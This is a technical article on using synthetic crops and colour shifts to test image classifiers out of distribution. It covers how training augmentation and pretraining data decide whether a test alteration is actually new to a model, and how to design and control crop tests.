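# Synthetic crops and colour shifts as out-of-distribution tests for image models

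## When a crop or a colour change counts as a distribution shift

Out-of-distribution testing measures how well a machine-learning model handles data unlike its training data. For image-recognition models, one of the simplest ways to get such data is to alter an existing test set, for example by cutting the edges off every picture or rotating its colours. Whether the altered pictures are unlike the training data depends on the model, because a crop that is new to one model may be common in another's training data.

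An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixels of an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled images, then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that this routine usually assumes the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. A distribution here is the whole population of labelled images that the collection procedure could have produced, each with its probability. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Most of the experiments below use one of two datasets. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 fine-grained categories, over a hundred of which are dog breeds. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among 10 classes.

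A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of images a model was trained on and the one it is tested on. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it comes from a distribution that the model's training did not cover, so the same image can be OOD for one model but not another.

### The formal set-up

A synthetic shift applies a known operation to existing images. Draw a labelled image (x, y) from the test distribution D. Draw an operation t from a set T, for example all crops that keep half of the area, or all hue rotations of up to 90 degrees. Give the model t(x) and count its answer as correct if it equals y. The accuracy under the shift is

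E_{t∼T} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(t(x)) = y ) ],

that is, the share of correct answers, averaged over the operations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruption by the same formula. If T holds only the operation that does nothing, the formula gives standard accuracy. Because it is an average, it differs from adversarial testing, where the tester searches for the t that does most damage to each particular image. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, draws that line for tests that slide the object across the frame: the choice of t must not depend on x.

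This recipe copies the label y from the original image x to the altered image t(x), without anyone labelling t(x) afresh. The label rule is P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) aim for a covariate shift, in which the distribution of images P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Copying y achieves this only if y is still the correct answer for t(x) and can still be recovered from it. If a crop removes a small bird from a photograph of a lawn, the altered test set contains a picture of bare lawn labelled "bird", a label such a picture would not have in the original distribution. The label rule has then changed along with the images, and no classifier could get that image right except by guessing from the grass.

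### One crop, two models

If a model is trained only on whole images, the objects in its training data appear at the size the photographer gave them, with all their surroundings. A crop that keeps 50% of the area and is enlarged to the model's input size doubles the area that a fully visible object fills and removes half of the scene, so it is a distribution shift for this model.

A second model could be trained on the same photographs with augmentation, which randomly alters training images but keeps their labels. Using different crops of one image is common practice, according to *Lost in Translation* (2024). The usual form is the random resized crop, which Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) describe in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*. It picks a random share of the area, by default from 8% to 100%, and an aspect ratio, then cuts a matching rectangle from any part of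 the image and resizes it, typically to 224 by 224 pixels. With those defaults, about 46% of the training crops keep half the area or less (0.42 divided by 0.92), so the 50% crop is ordinary for the second model. Gunasekar gives the general rule that augmentation changes the training distribution, and that there is no distribution shift if training used exactly the t(x) of the test.

Training on crops can also make ordinary test images fall outside the usual training distribution. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a fairly small convolutional network) on ImageNet, keeping the crop range at 8% to 100% of the image area but changing how often each size came up. Standard accuracy was 70.11% when all sizes were equally likely. It was 63.74% when the sizes were skewed heavily towards small crops, hardly better than the 63.49% they got with no crop augmentation. Under the skewed setting,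 only about one training crop in 450 keeps half the area or more, so the model rarely saw anything like an ordinary test image. Bouchacourt and colleagues attributed part of the effect to this mismatch in apparent object size between training and testing. Small crops also miss the object more often, which probably lowered accuracy too.

Training augmentation can cover some operations and not others, so each one has to be checked separately. An ImageNet recipe in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) combines random resized crops, which keep at least 8% of the image area, with colour jitter, which multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and leaves hue unchanged. For a model trained this way, a 50% crop and a 20% cut in brightness both fall within the augmentation, but a hue rotation falls outside it.

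How similar two alterations look to a person is a poor guide to whether one is a distribution shift for a network trained on the other. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks from scratch on a 16-category version of ImageNet, each with one kind of distortion. Each network beat human observers on its own distortion. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored at about chance on uniform noise, though the two look much the same to people. When a network was trained on every distortion except one of these noises, its accuracy on the missing noise was still only around 11 to 14%. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got above 70%.

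Those results are extreme, and a model won't necessarily fail on OOD images. The same study found that standard networks did about as well as people on greyscale pictures. Gunasekar trained on CIFAR with random shifts of at most 4 pixels and tested with shifts of up to 8; training with the small shifts made every architecture more robust to the larger ones. Including a transformation in training doesn't guarantee success on it, either. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), adding random rotations and translations to training greatly improved accuracy on such images for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but less so for ImageNet. OOD describes how the test images relate to the training images, so the model's performance on them has to be measured separately.

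### Unseen or only rare

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines two ways in which training data can fail to cover a value v of an attribute such as colour. The value is unseen if p_train(v) = 0 while p_test(v) > 0, meaning that it lies outside the support of the training distribution, the set of values that training could have produced. It is rare if p_train(v) is above zero but far smaller than p_test(v). If a model learns to name shapes from red and blue examples and is then tested on green ones, green is unseen. If training included only a handful of red shapes and the test has plenty, red is rare. Wiles and colleagues treat the unseen case as the limit of the rare one and say that shifts lie on a continuum.

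They also describe a case that is important for colour tests, in which the training set has mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, and the test set mixes colours and shapes freely. Only the pairings are new, not the colours or shapes. Recolouring photographs often produces this kind of shift. For example, it can produce a blue banana, which is rare in photographs even though blue objects and bananas are both common.

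For computer-generated images, one can sometimes determine the support of the training distribution. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) trained models on simple artificial scenes and tested them on altered ones, including centre crops enlarged back to the original size and scenes in which one object had a random colour shift. They left out the colour shift for the Multi-dSprites dataset because its training images already covered the entire RGB colour space, so the shift used on the other datasets would have tested nothing new.

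People take photographs from close up and from across the street, cut off feet and heads, and shoot at dusk or under yellow lamps. A training set of whole photographs therefore contains many that look like crops of a wider view and many with a colour cast, and models learn from this variation. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured how far a network's internal representation of an image moves when the image changes. Training made the representation move less under translation and under changes of appearance such as brightness, and standard augmentation reduced the movement under translation only slightly further. They conclude that the invariance comes mainly from the data itself.

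Even for a model trained without crop augmentation, a 50% crop is usually rare rather than unseen. How rare depends on severity, the strength setting of the operation. A slight darkening is barely a shift, while turning the hue halfway round the colour circle, so that grass comes out magenta, is a large one. Augmentation ranges have hard limits. For example, a recipe whose crops cover at least 8% of the image never produces a 5% crop, and Modas warns that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not give robustness to larger ones. But the training photographs already vary before any augmentation, which makes the limits of what the model has seen less sharp.

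OOD is a matter of degree, so it is useful to measure it. Li and colleagues compared LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, with two sets of distorted pictures: the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C and their own LAION-C, which uses deliberately outlandish distortions. They measured the FID, a distance between the features of two image collections, and found that it was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. They also easily found pictures in LAION with the kinds of noise, blur and compression that ImageNet-C adds. Those corruptions may be new to a model trained only on ImageNet, but much less so to one trained on web images. Li and colleagues also cite current models' low scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is further out of distribution. This evidence is weaker, because a distortion can lower scores simply by destroying the information a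 classifier needs.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Cropping every ImageNet test image to half its area makes a synthetic shift. Corruption benchmarks are synthetic shifts with a fixed set of degradations at set strengths. ImageNet-C, for example, has 15 corruptions at five levels each. ImageNetV2 is a natural shift, made up of new photographs that researchers collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set. The distinction is based on where the images came from, so it does not determine how far they are from a given model's training data.

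Testers like crops and colour changes because they are practical. Synthetic shifts are, as Taori and colleagues put it, precisely defined and easy to apply to arbitrary images, and nobody has to take or label new photographs. Testers can also adjust the severity. In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022), rotating the test images by 5 degrees reduced accuracy by 0.48 percentage points, 10 degrees by 1.23, 25 degrees by 5.07 and 45 degrees by 12.41. Testing at several severities shows where a model starts to fail, which a single new set of photographs cannot do.

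Perhaps the largest advantage is that every altered image is paired with an original that has the same object, light and label. If the model gets the original right and the crop wrong, the cropping caused the error. With a separate set of photographs, the new ones might just be harder. But the pairing isolates the intended change only if the operation changes nothing else. Gunasekar needed blank borders to make room for large shifts of position, and added them to both the training and test images. Earlier experiments had padded only the test images, so their models were tested on unfamiliar borders as well as unfamiliar positions.

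### The question such a test can answer

A crop or colour test can measure how much a particular model's accuracy changes when one known property of the images changes by a known amount and everything else stays the same. If the model's training augmentation included the operation, the result shows how well the model learned from it; otherwise, the result is evidence about generalisation to new conditions.

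In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested a system that spots wrongly assembled products, training it both with and without brightness and zoom-out augmentation. Each test picture was randomly left alone, darkened or zoomed out. They scored the system by AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a sound one, where guessing gives 50%. With both augmentations, the system went from 94.9% on clean images to 94.1% on the mixed set. Without either, it went from 93.2% to 92.5%, while existing detectors that score a picture by its distance from normal examples lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points. Although the system's two drops are almost equal, Efe and Temizel rightly assess robustness only by the version trained without either augmentation. Even for that version, "without either" describes only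 the fine-tuning. Both versions started from a network pretrained on other images, and the comparison does not control the range of brightness and framing in those images.

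## Checking what the model saw in training

A developer typically takes a network that another group pretrained on a very large collection of images, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set for a particular task. Each round of training has its own images and augmentation, and the test adds its own preprocessing. Whether a 50% crop or a hue rotation is new to the model depends on all of these, so a tester should record them before running the test.

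### Making the list

The tester first lists every operation that crops, resizes or recolours images during pretraining, fine-tuning and test preprocessing. The list includes each operation's range of settings and the probability that training applies it to a given image. It also gives the size in pixels of the image that reaches the network at each stage. The tester then marks each planned test setting as inside or outside the range at each stage.

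*Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) gives enough detail for a worked example. Its model outlines cells in microscope images. Pretraining used DINO, a self-supervised method that trains the network, without labels, to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Each crop kept between 5% and 100% of the image's area. Brightness and contrast varied with a jitter strength of 0.4, which by the usual convention multiplies each by a random factor from 0.6 to 1.4. With probability 0.1, training also solarized the image, inverting only the pixels brighter than a threshold. Fine-tuning used no crops, kept brightness between 95% and 105% of the original, and sometimes inverted the whole image. A tester could mark some possible settings for this model as follows.

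| Test setting | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to 50% of the area | inside | outside (no crops) |
| Crop to 3% of the area | outside | outside (no crops) |
| Brightness × 0.97 | inside | inside |
| Brightness × 0.7 | inside | outside |
| Brightness × 0.5 | outside | outside |
| Full inversion | partly (solarization) | inside |
| Hue rotation | outside | outside |

Rows where only pretraining covers the setting are hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may have preserved or reduced the model's tolerance of a 30% cut in brightness, and we can't tell which from the list. Using a narrower range of augmentations in fine-tuning can be deliberate. The developers tried stronger augmentation at this stage and found that it lowered performance on both validation data and data from outside the training set.

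It also helps to know which weights each stage changed. In *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the pretrained network stayed frozen while the layers on top of it learned to outline polyps in medical images. Their training included rotations of up to 45 degrees and, with 30% probability, colour jitter. Only those layers could learn from these changes, so the pretrained features still reflect whatever colours and framings the pretraining contained.

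Checking the range of each operation separately can overstate how much the training data covered. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a DINO-based network whose colour augmentation adds between -0.1 and 0.1 to brightness, multiplies saturation and contrast by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, and shifts hue by between -0.03 and 0.03. If the hue scale runs from 0 to 1 round the colour circle, 0.03 is about 11 degrees, so a 30-degree rotation is well outside the training range. Training draws the four values independently. If the draws are uniform, all four fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges in one image out of 10,000 on average. A test image that is dark, dull, flat and slightly shifted in hue can therefore be within every range even though that combination was very rare in training.

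The name of an image operation doesn't reliably show whether it overlaps with the change used in a test. To train a version of their defect detector without exposure to the test's brightness change, Efe and Temizel removed brightness adjustments and several other operations, including contrast, tone curves and sharpening. A tone curve also makes pixels lighter or darker. They kept blur and noise, and acknowledge that these may have contributed to the robustness they measured.

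### The usual ImageNet recipe

A standard ImageNet classifier is trained on random resized crops, which by default cover 8% to 100% of the image's area and are scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Testing usually resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts a 224-pixel square from the centre, so even an "unaltered" test image is a crop. It keeps 77% of a square photograph, but only 51% of one with a 3:2 aspect ratio. Any crop the tester makes is in addition to this one. If a tester cuts a square photograph to half its area before the normal preprocessing, the network sees 38% of the original.

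In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated how this difference changes the apparent size of objects. An object of height R at a distance Z from the camera is r = f·R/Z pixels high in the photograph, where f is the focal length in pixels. Most cameras have a similar field of view, so for a photograph of H by W pixels, f is roughly k√(HW), where k is a constant close to 1.

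Suppose that the photograph is square and that a square training crop keeps a share σ of each side, and hence σ² of the area. Resizing it to K_train pixels multiplies all lengths by K_train / (σ√(HW)). The factor √(HW) cancels, and the height of the object as the network receives it is

r_train = k · K_train · (R/Z) / σ.

At test time the whole photograph shrinks or grows to K_image pixels per side before the central cut, which removes the margins but does not rescale anything. The height is then

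r_test = k · K_image · (R/Z).

Dividing one by the other removes the object and the camera altogether:

r_test / r_train = σ · K_image / K_train.

With the usual values, K_image / K_train is 256/224, or about 1.14. The share of the area is uniform between 0.08 and 1, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1, and its average is (2/3)(1 − 0.28³)/(1 − 0.28²), or about 0.71. An object in a test image therefore appears, on average, at about 0.8 times its height in training, and in the extreme case at about a third. Most training crops discard part of the scene and enlarge the rest, while the test shows most of the scene. About three quarters of the training crops keep less than 77% of the area, and these all show the object larger than the test does.

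This makes crop tests harder to interpret. A crop that keeps 64% of the area and is resized to fill the frame makes everything 1.25 times as tall, which exactly cancels a ratio of 0.8. The mildly cropped test set is then closer to the training data in apparent size than the clean test set is. Accuracy may still fall because the crop removes part of the scene, but a small drop at that severity is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar sizes.

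### Correcting the size mismatch

As a remedy, Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test image and the crop together, so that the network receives the same region at a higher resolution. Enlarging only the image and keeping the 224-pixel crop would discard more of the picture and sometimes part of the object. They calculated that the best enlargement would be about 1.25 times, or a crop of 280 pixels. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained at 224 pixels was 77.0% accurate when tested at 224 pixels, 78.0% at 256 and 76.6% at 448. Of the sizes they tried, 288 pixels gave the highest accuracy, 78.4%, and is close to the predicted size.

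Larger inputs also give the network's final layer values unlike those it was trained on. Before that layer, the network averages each feature over a grid of positions, 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one, and averages over more positions vary less and are less often zero. Touvron and colleagues compensated by fine-tuning only the classifier and the last batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the features, on training images prepared the same way as test images. This raised accuracy to 79.0% at a test size of 384 pixels. A network trained at only 128 pixels and then fine-tuned for 224 reached 77.1%, about the same as one trained at 224 from the start.

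A higher resolution also gives the network more detail, so these gains alone don't prove that apparent size was the cause. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*. They trained one ResNet-18 on 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of the same images and compared it with networks trained at a single size. If the mismatch in apparent size matters, adding small versions should help at 224 pixels, because it reduces the average object size in training towards that in the test. Adding large versions should hurt at 96 pixels, because it increases the mismatch. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points at 224 pixels and fell by 0.8 at 96. Both kinds of network were tested on the same images, so extra detail at test time can't explain the difference.

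The central crop causes a separate problem when the object is off to one side or the picture is very long. Ahmad, Jafarzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Performance of Pre-Trained Networks by Matched Augmentation Distributions*, show ImageNet pictures in which it removes animals' heads and tails. They averaged a network's predictions over 10 or 20 random crops of each test image, and gained between 1.08 and 2.07 points on five ResNets without retraining. Their description of this as matching the test to the training distribution is only partly right, because the crops varied in position but not in scale. All were 224-pixel squares from an image whose shorter side was 256 pixels. The gain more likely comes from covering the edges of the picture and from averaging several predictions, which tends to help whatever the crops look like.

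Testers should record the resize and the central cut along with everything else, and keep both the same at every severity. Changing the test size alone moved the ResNet-50's score by 1.4 points, more than the drop caused by some mild shifts.

### Artificial scenes, where the training range is known

Computer-generated images make it much easier to check what a model saw in training, because the program that draws them determines what they can contain. Dittadi and colleagues used such images to test object-centric models, which learn without labels to describe a scene as a set of separate objects. They trained four of these models, plus two kinds of autoencoder that compress the whole scene into a single vector, on five datasets. On each dataset, they trained each object-centric model from ten random starting points and each autoencoder from five, which produced 250 trained models in total.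 They trained all of them only on the original scenes and introduced the alterations at test time.

The crop test kept the middle two thirds of each image's height and width, or 44% of its area, and enlarged the result to the original size, which made objects 1.5 times as tall. The colour test applied colour jitter with a strength of 0.5 to one random object in each scene of CLEVR, Tetrominoes and Shapestacks. Multi-dSprites was unsuitable for the colour test because its objects already take every colour, so a colour shift would not be out of distribution, but it could still be used for the crop test.

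Dittadi and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to score how well the models separated the objects. This index measures the agreement between two groupings of the pixels, corrected for chance. Recolouring one object usually made little difference to the score, although one model did worse on Tetrominoes. Cropping often lowered it significantly. The researchers also trained small networks to predict properties such as shape and position from the models' representations. Recolouring an object often made these predictions much worse for that object but hardly changed them for the unaltered objects in the same image.

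Dittadi and colleagues then retrained the small networks on altered scenes to test whether the information was still present in a form the original networks couldn't use. Retraining improved predictions slightly for cropping and other changes to the whole scene, but not significantly for changes to one object. They conclude that the shift had damaged the representation itself. These results don't show that the models handle colour better than framing, because the crop altered the entire scene and could cut objects in two, while the colour change affected one object and left its outline intact.

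### Augmentation that resembles nothing in the test

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) tested whether augmentation that doesn't resemble a test can still affect its result. They knew every possible image in their task because they made them all by rotating one picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes through all angles. They trained a network to identify which picture a rotated copy came from, using some angles for training and others for testing.

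They then added random crops or horizontal flips to the training. Rotating a picture cannot produce its mirror image or a cropped view of it, so these extra images were outside the task's distribution, and nothing like them appeared in the test. Both still improved accuracy, the crops by a wide margin. The crops also helped when the network had to match rotated CIFAR-10 pictures it had never seen to the training picture of the same class.

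Geiping and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Random augmentation keeps the training signal varied late in training, and the network settles on weights that can change somewhat without much increase in error, a property researchers often associate with better generalisation. The experiment used only ten base pictures and one type of network, but it is enough to show that unrelated augmentation can't be ignored. A model trained with heavy cropping may do well on a hue test even if its training included no hue changes. The hue test is still OOD for that model, even though the good score reflects the cropping. A tester therefore cannot conclude from a high score that the model must have seen the operation in training.

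### One network per distortion

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people in the best-known experiment on what a network gains from training on a distortion. They first showed twelve kinds of altered image to three standard networks and to human observers in a laboratory, who gave 82,880 answers in all. The observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale and opponent-colour images. People were slightly better with low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. The networks' answers also became odd as the images got worse, with one network labelling almost every image a bottle under strong noise.

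The second part, which tests separately trained networks, is the one relevant to auditing. These networks trained on distortion strengths drawn at random from the levels used in the test, so by design they outperformed people within their training range. Compared with a network trained on ordinary colour images, a specialised network did slightly better on a few of the other distortions and worse on some. Training on one distortion generally did not transfer to others, and the most striking failures were between two similar kinds of noise.

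Networks trained on uniform noise together with one further distortion did better on the distortions in their training and on a few others. But these networks had also trained for twice as long, and a network trained for the longer time on noise alone improved too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore attributed much of the gain to the longer training. They concluded that augmentation with distortions might not be enough to make networks generalise.

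Later work has qualified that conclusion by showing that a broad mixture of mild operations can achieve what single heavy distortions did not. Geiping and colleagues trained networks with TrivialAug, which picks at random from 14 common geometric and colour operations, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a corruption benchmark. The augmentation helped more on this benchmark than any number of additional unaltered training images. On ordinary test images, it helped only as much as about 100,000 extra images when the training set had 50,000, and its benefit shrank as the training set grew. Some of the 14 operations, such as contrast changes, resemble corruptions in the benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer to entirely new distortions than it may seem.

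The larger change since 2018 is in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues knew exactly which distortions each network had seen because they trained the networks themselves on known sets. Li and colleagues argue that models trained on LAION have probably met all realistic corruptions, not just those in ImageNet-C. The 2018 experiment therefore can't be repeated with a downloaded model of this kind, because no common distortion can be assumed absent from its training data. The experiment still shows what happens when a network hasn't seen a distortion, but testers can no longer use it to predict how a current model will handle noise or blur.

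### When the training is undisclosed

Many current models come with incomplete information about their training data, their augmentation or both. DINOv3, a recent self-supervised model, is only partly documented. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation*, its pretraining data were automatically selected from public Instagram images. Instagram users often crop their photographs and apply colour filters before posting them, so the data almost certainly include many images that a crop or colour test would count as altered, although nobody has published how many or how strongly they were altered.

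The augmentation is better documented, at least for a smaller version of the training. *Growing to See* (2026) follows the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet. The recipe takes two global crops from each image, which keep 32% to 100% of the area at 224 by 224 pixels, and eight local crops, which keep 5% to 32% at 96 by 96. It also includes colour jitter, conversion to greyscale, blur and solarization. A greyscale test is therefore within the recipe's range, and a crop to 20% of the area apparently is too.

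The second of these is misleading because the local crops are only 96 pixels wide. A local crop at the 5% limit enlarges the scene by 1/√0.05, or about 4.5 times, relative to the frame, but in pixels its objects are only about 1.9 times as tall as they would be in the whole picture at 224. A 20% crop shown at 224 pixels makes them 2.2 times as tall, which is more than any crop in this training. By the same arithmetic, every test crop below about 27% of the area enlarges objects more than the training crops did, even though those crops went down to 5% of the area. The photographs include some close-ups, so the model would still have seen objects this large, but rarely.

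Training recipes with the same name can use different crops. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) applies DINO to street-level photographs. Its default global crops keep 40% to 100% of the image area and its local crops keep 5% to 40%, with a width-to-height ratio between 0.75 and 1.333. Resizing these crops to a square stretches or squeezes the scene. Some of the models then trained for another 50 passes through the data with crops that preserve the original proportions. The description "trained with DINO augmentation" would fit all of these models, but a tester could not tell from it whether a 35% crop at 224 pixels was inside the training range.

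If the ranges are missing, the tester should look first for the configuration file of the exact weights, then for the method's published recipe, and record which source each range comes from. For example, the ImageNet recipe for DINOv3 is good evidence about models trained with it but weaker evidence about the weights trained on Instagram pictures. If neither source exists, the tester should enter "unknown".

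If the entry for a web-scale model is unknown, it is safer to assume that its training covered moderate crops and ordinary colour changes. The test can still measure how much a stated alteration lowers accuracy, which is often what a user needs to know, but it can't show that the model generalises to images outside its training. Showing that requires either a model whose training is known, which may mean training one, or alterations so strange that web images are unlikely to contain them. Li and colleagues used such alterations for the six distortions in LAION-C. However, strange alterations are less relevant to the images a model will be given in use.

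### Ranking downloaded models

Missing training details do most harm when a tester downloads a dozen models and ranks them by their results on the same crop test. Suppose one is a ResNet trained with the usual ImageNet recipe and another is a DINOv3 model with a classifier on top. The ResNet has seen crops that make objects up to 3.5 times as tall as in the whole picture, while the limit for the DINOv3 model is 1.9 times. A test on 20% crops at 224 pixels is therefore inside the ResNet's training range but outside the other model's. If the ResNet wins, the reason may be how its training images were cropped and have nothing to do with its architecture. The DINOv3 model could also win because of its training, which explicitly rewards matching outputs for different crops of one image.

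Training recipes affect accuracy enough to make this a serious concern. When Bouchacourt and colleagues changed only how often each crop size appeared in training, the standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 changed by 6.4 points. For comparison, Touvron and colleagues report a 6.8-point gap between the standard ResNet-50 (76.1%) and PNASNet-5-Large (82.9%), which has more than three times as many parameters. Both results are for clean images, and the recipe could easily matter more on a crop test.

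Test preprocessing can also bias the ranking. In the tests by Ahmad and colleagues, averaging over random crops helped small ResNets more than large ones, so the single central crop had disadvantaged the small ones more. A comparison requires the same procedure for all models, but that procedure may still suit some models better than others.

A tester who can't retrain the models with and without the augmentation can partly control for its effect by comparing only models trained with the same crop and colour ranges. If there are too few of those, the results table should list each model's training ranges next to its score and mark every test setting that falls inside one model's range but outside another's. A difference between two models at such a setting is not evidence that one architecture is more robust.

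## Building a crop test

Before cropping any images, a tester has to choose how much of the area to keep, the crop's shape and position, the size to scale it to, the interpolation method and how to handle padding. Two tests that both keep 25% of the image can differ so much in the other choices that their results are not comparable.

### Choosing the crop

The usual measure of severity is s, the share of the area kept. A square crop of a square image keeps a share √s of each side, so enlarging it to the original size multiplies every length by 1/√s. Keeping 50% of the area makes objects 1.41 times as tall, and keeping 25% makes them twice as tall. Equal steps in area therefore don't enlarge objects equally. Going from 100% to 75% makes objects 15% taller, but going from 30% to 5% makes them almost two and a half times as tall. Halving the area at each step (100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5%) enlarges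 objects by the same factor each time.

The shape of the crop also matters, because most networks take a square input. Resizing a 4:3 crop to a square makes everything in it a third taller relative to its width. This distortion is itself a shift, so square crops are simpler to interpret. But the largest square that fits in a 3:2 photograph covers 67% of its area, so a square crop can't cover 80%. One solution is to cut the central square out of every photograph first, treat that as the unaltered image, and measure s relative to it.

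The crop can be central, random or placed around the object. A central crop usually keeps the object in view because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A random crop often cuts through the object. An object-centred crop needs a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the object, for every image. The crop then depends on the image, which is acceptable as long as the tester sets the boxes without looking at any model's answers.

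The tester then has to resize the crop to the model's input size. The usual preprocessing includes a central cut, which would trim the crop a second time. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) avoids this by resizing the shorter side to 224 pixels, so a square crop reaches the network whole. The unaltered images need to be resized the same way. For a vision transformer, which divides its input into square patches, the input size should also be a multiple of the patch width. A square input S pixels wide, with patches P pixels wide, gives S²/P² patches (*Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization*, 2025). *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) used 14-pixel patches, so its small training crops had to be 98 pixels wide instead of the usual 96.

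Enlarging an image requires interpolation to compute the missing pixels, and its effect on a crop test depends on whether the tester crops or resizes first. Suppose a photograph is 448 pixels square and the network takes inputs 224 pixels square. Cropping a square of half the photograph's width gives 224 pixels a side, which needs no enlargement and shows the object in finer detail than the whole photograph shrunk to 224. If the tester shrinks the photograph first, the same crop is only 112 pixels square, and interpolation has to supply three quarters of the final pixels. Both are 25% crops, but the first can raise accuracy on small objects, while the second blurs them. The interpolation method matters less but still needs recording, because bilinear interpolation gives softer edges than bicubic, and image libraries differ in whether they blur an image before shrinking it.

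Padding fills the part of the frame that the picture doesn't cover. A crop test needs padding only when it zooms out or moves the crop window past the edge of the image. The padding then adds a straight artificial border that few photographs contain.

For a square image of side W, the sampling procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the list of area shares, and compute the crop's side w = W√s for each.
2. For each image, draw two numbers u and v uniformly between 0 and 1, and save them.
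3. Place the left edge of the crop at u(W − w) and the top edge at v(W − w).
4. Resize the crop to the model's input size with the chosen interpolation.
5. Give every model the same crops, and repeat with new values of u and v if one crop per image gives too noisy a result.

Using the same u and v at every severity places each smaller crop inside all the larger ones. Increasing the severity then only removes parts of the scene, so newly visible content can't explain a change in the model's answer.

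### A worked example

Suppose a 224-pixel square image has a 100-pixel square object in the centre. A random 112-pixel square crop keeps (112/224)² = 25% of the image's area and doubles the width and height of everything in it relative to the frame.

The object runs from pixel 62 to pixel 162 in each direction. The crop's left edge x is uniform between 0 and 112. If x is below 50, the crop stops short of the object's right side and shows x + 50 pixels of its width. Between 50 and 62 it shows all 100 pixels, and above 62 it shows 162 − x. The average visible width is

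(50 × 75 + 12 × 100 + 50 × 75) / 112 = 77.7 pixels.

The vertical position is independent and follows the same rule, so the crop shows on average 0.777² of the object, or about 60%. It contains the whole object only if the horizontal and vertical positions both fall within their 12-pixel ranges, which happens in (12/112)² = 1.1% of cases, or (13/113)² = 1.3% with whole-pixel positions. The crop shows less than half of the object in about 31% of cases, and only a quarter in the worst case.

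A central crop of the same size always shows the whole object. Both tests keep 25% of the area, but the central crop tests recognition of a large, complete object with little background, while random crops mostly test recognition of fragments. A random crop of this image is certain to include the whole object only if it is at least 162 pixels wide, which keeps 52% of the area. A severity curve for random crops would therefore bend near 52% because smaller crops can cut off part of the object, regardless of how a model handles size or context.

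Discarding the random crops that cut the object leaves an unfair sample of positions, because in every remaining crop the object is within 6 pixels of the centre before enlargement.

### Five changes in one operation

The random 112-pixel crop changes five properties of the image at once:

- The object's centre, which was in the middle of the frame, is now equally likely to be anywhere in it.
- The object is twice as tall.
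- On average, 40% of it is missing.
- About 84% of the background has gone.
- If the crop came from the 224-pixel version, the picture is blurred.

Any of these could cause a drop in accuracy, so a test meant to explain the drop needs a control for each.

| Change | Control | What else the control changes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Move a crop of fixed size, using only images whose object stays inside every crop | Thin strips of background at the edges |
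| Apparent size | Enlarge the whole 224-pixel image to 448 pixels and give the network all of it | Blur, and unfamiliar values in the final layer |
| Visible part | Keep the original scale and cover only the part of the object that the crop would cut off | Artificial edges on the object |
| Context | Keep the original scale and cover everything outside a window that holds the whole object | Artificial edges around the window |
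| Sharpness | Shrink the whole image to 112 pixels and enlarge it back to 224 | Almost nothing |

The sharpness control is the easiest to run and should be included in every crop test that enlarges the crops. The size control works only with networks that accept larger inputs. The changes can also interact, for example when a model can recognise a blurred object only from its surroundings. The drops under the five controls therefore may not add up to the drop under the crop.

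Shifman and Weiss applied the position control in *Lost in Translation*. They resized images to 256 pixels and moved a 224-pixel crop within them, using 1,000 ImageNet images whose object fit in the central 192 pixels, the area that every possible crop includes. In a separate comparison of crop sizes, the self-supervised model DINOv2 became more accurate as the crop grew, and it was only slightly more accurate on central crops than on random ones. That gap is smaller than one might expect from the worked example, probably because many ImageNet objects fill much of the picture and a random crop still shows a recognisable part.

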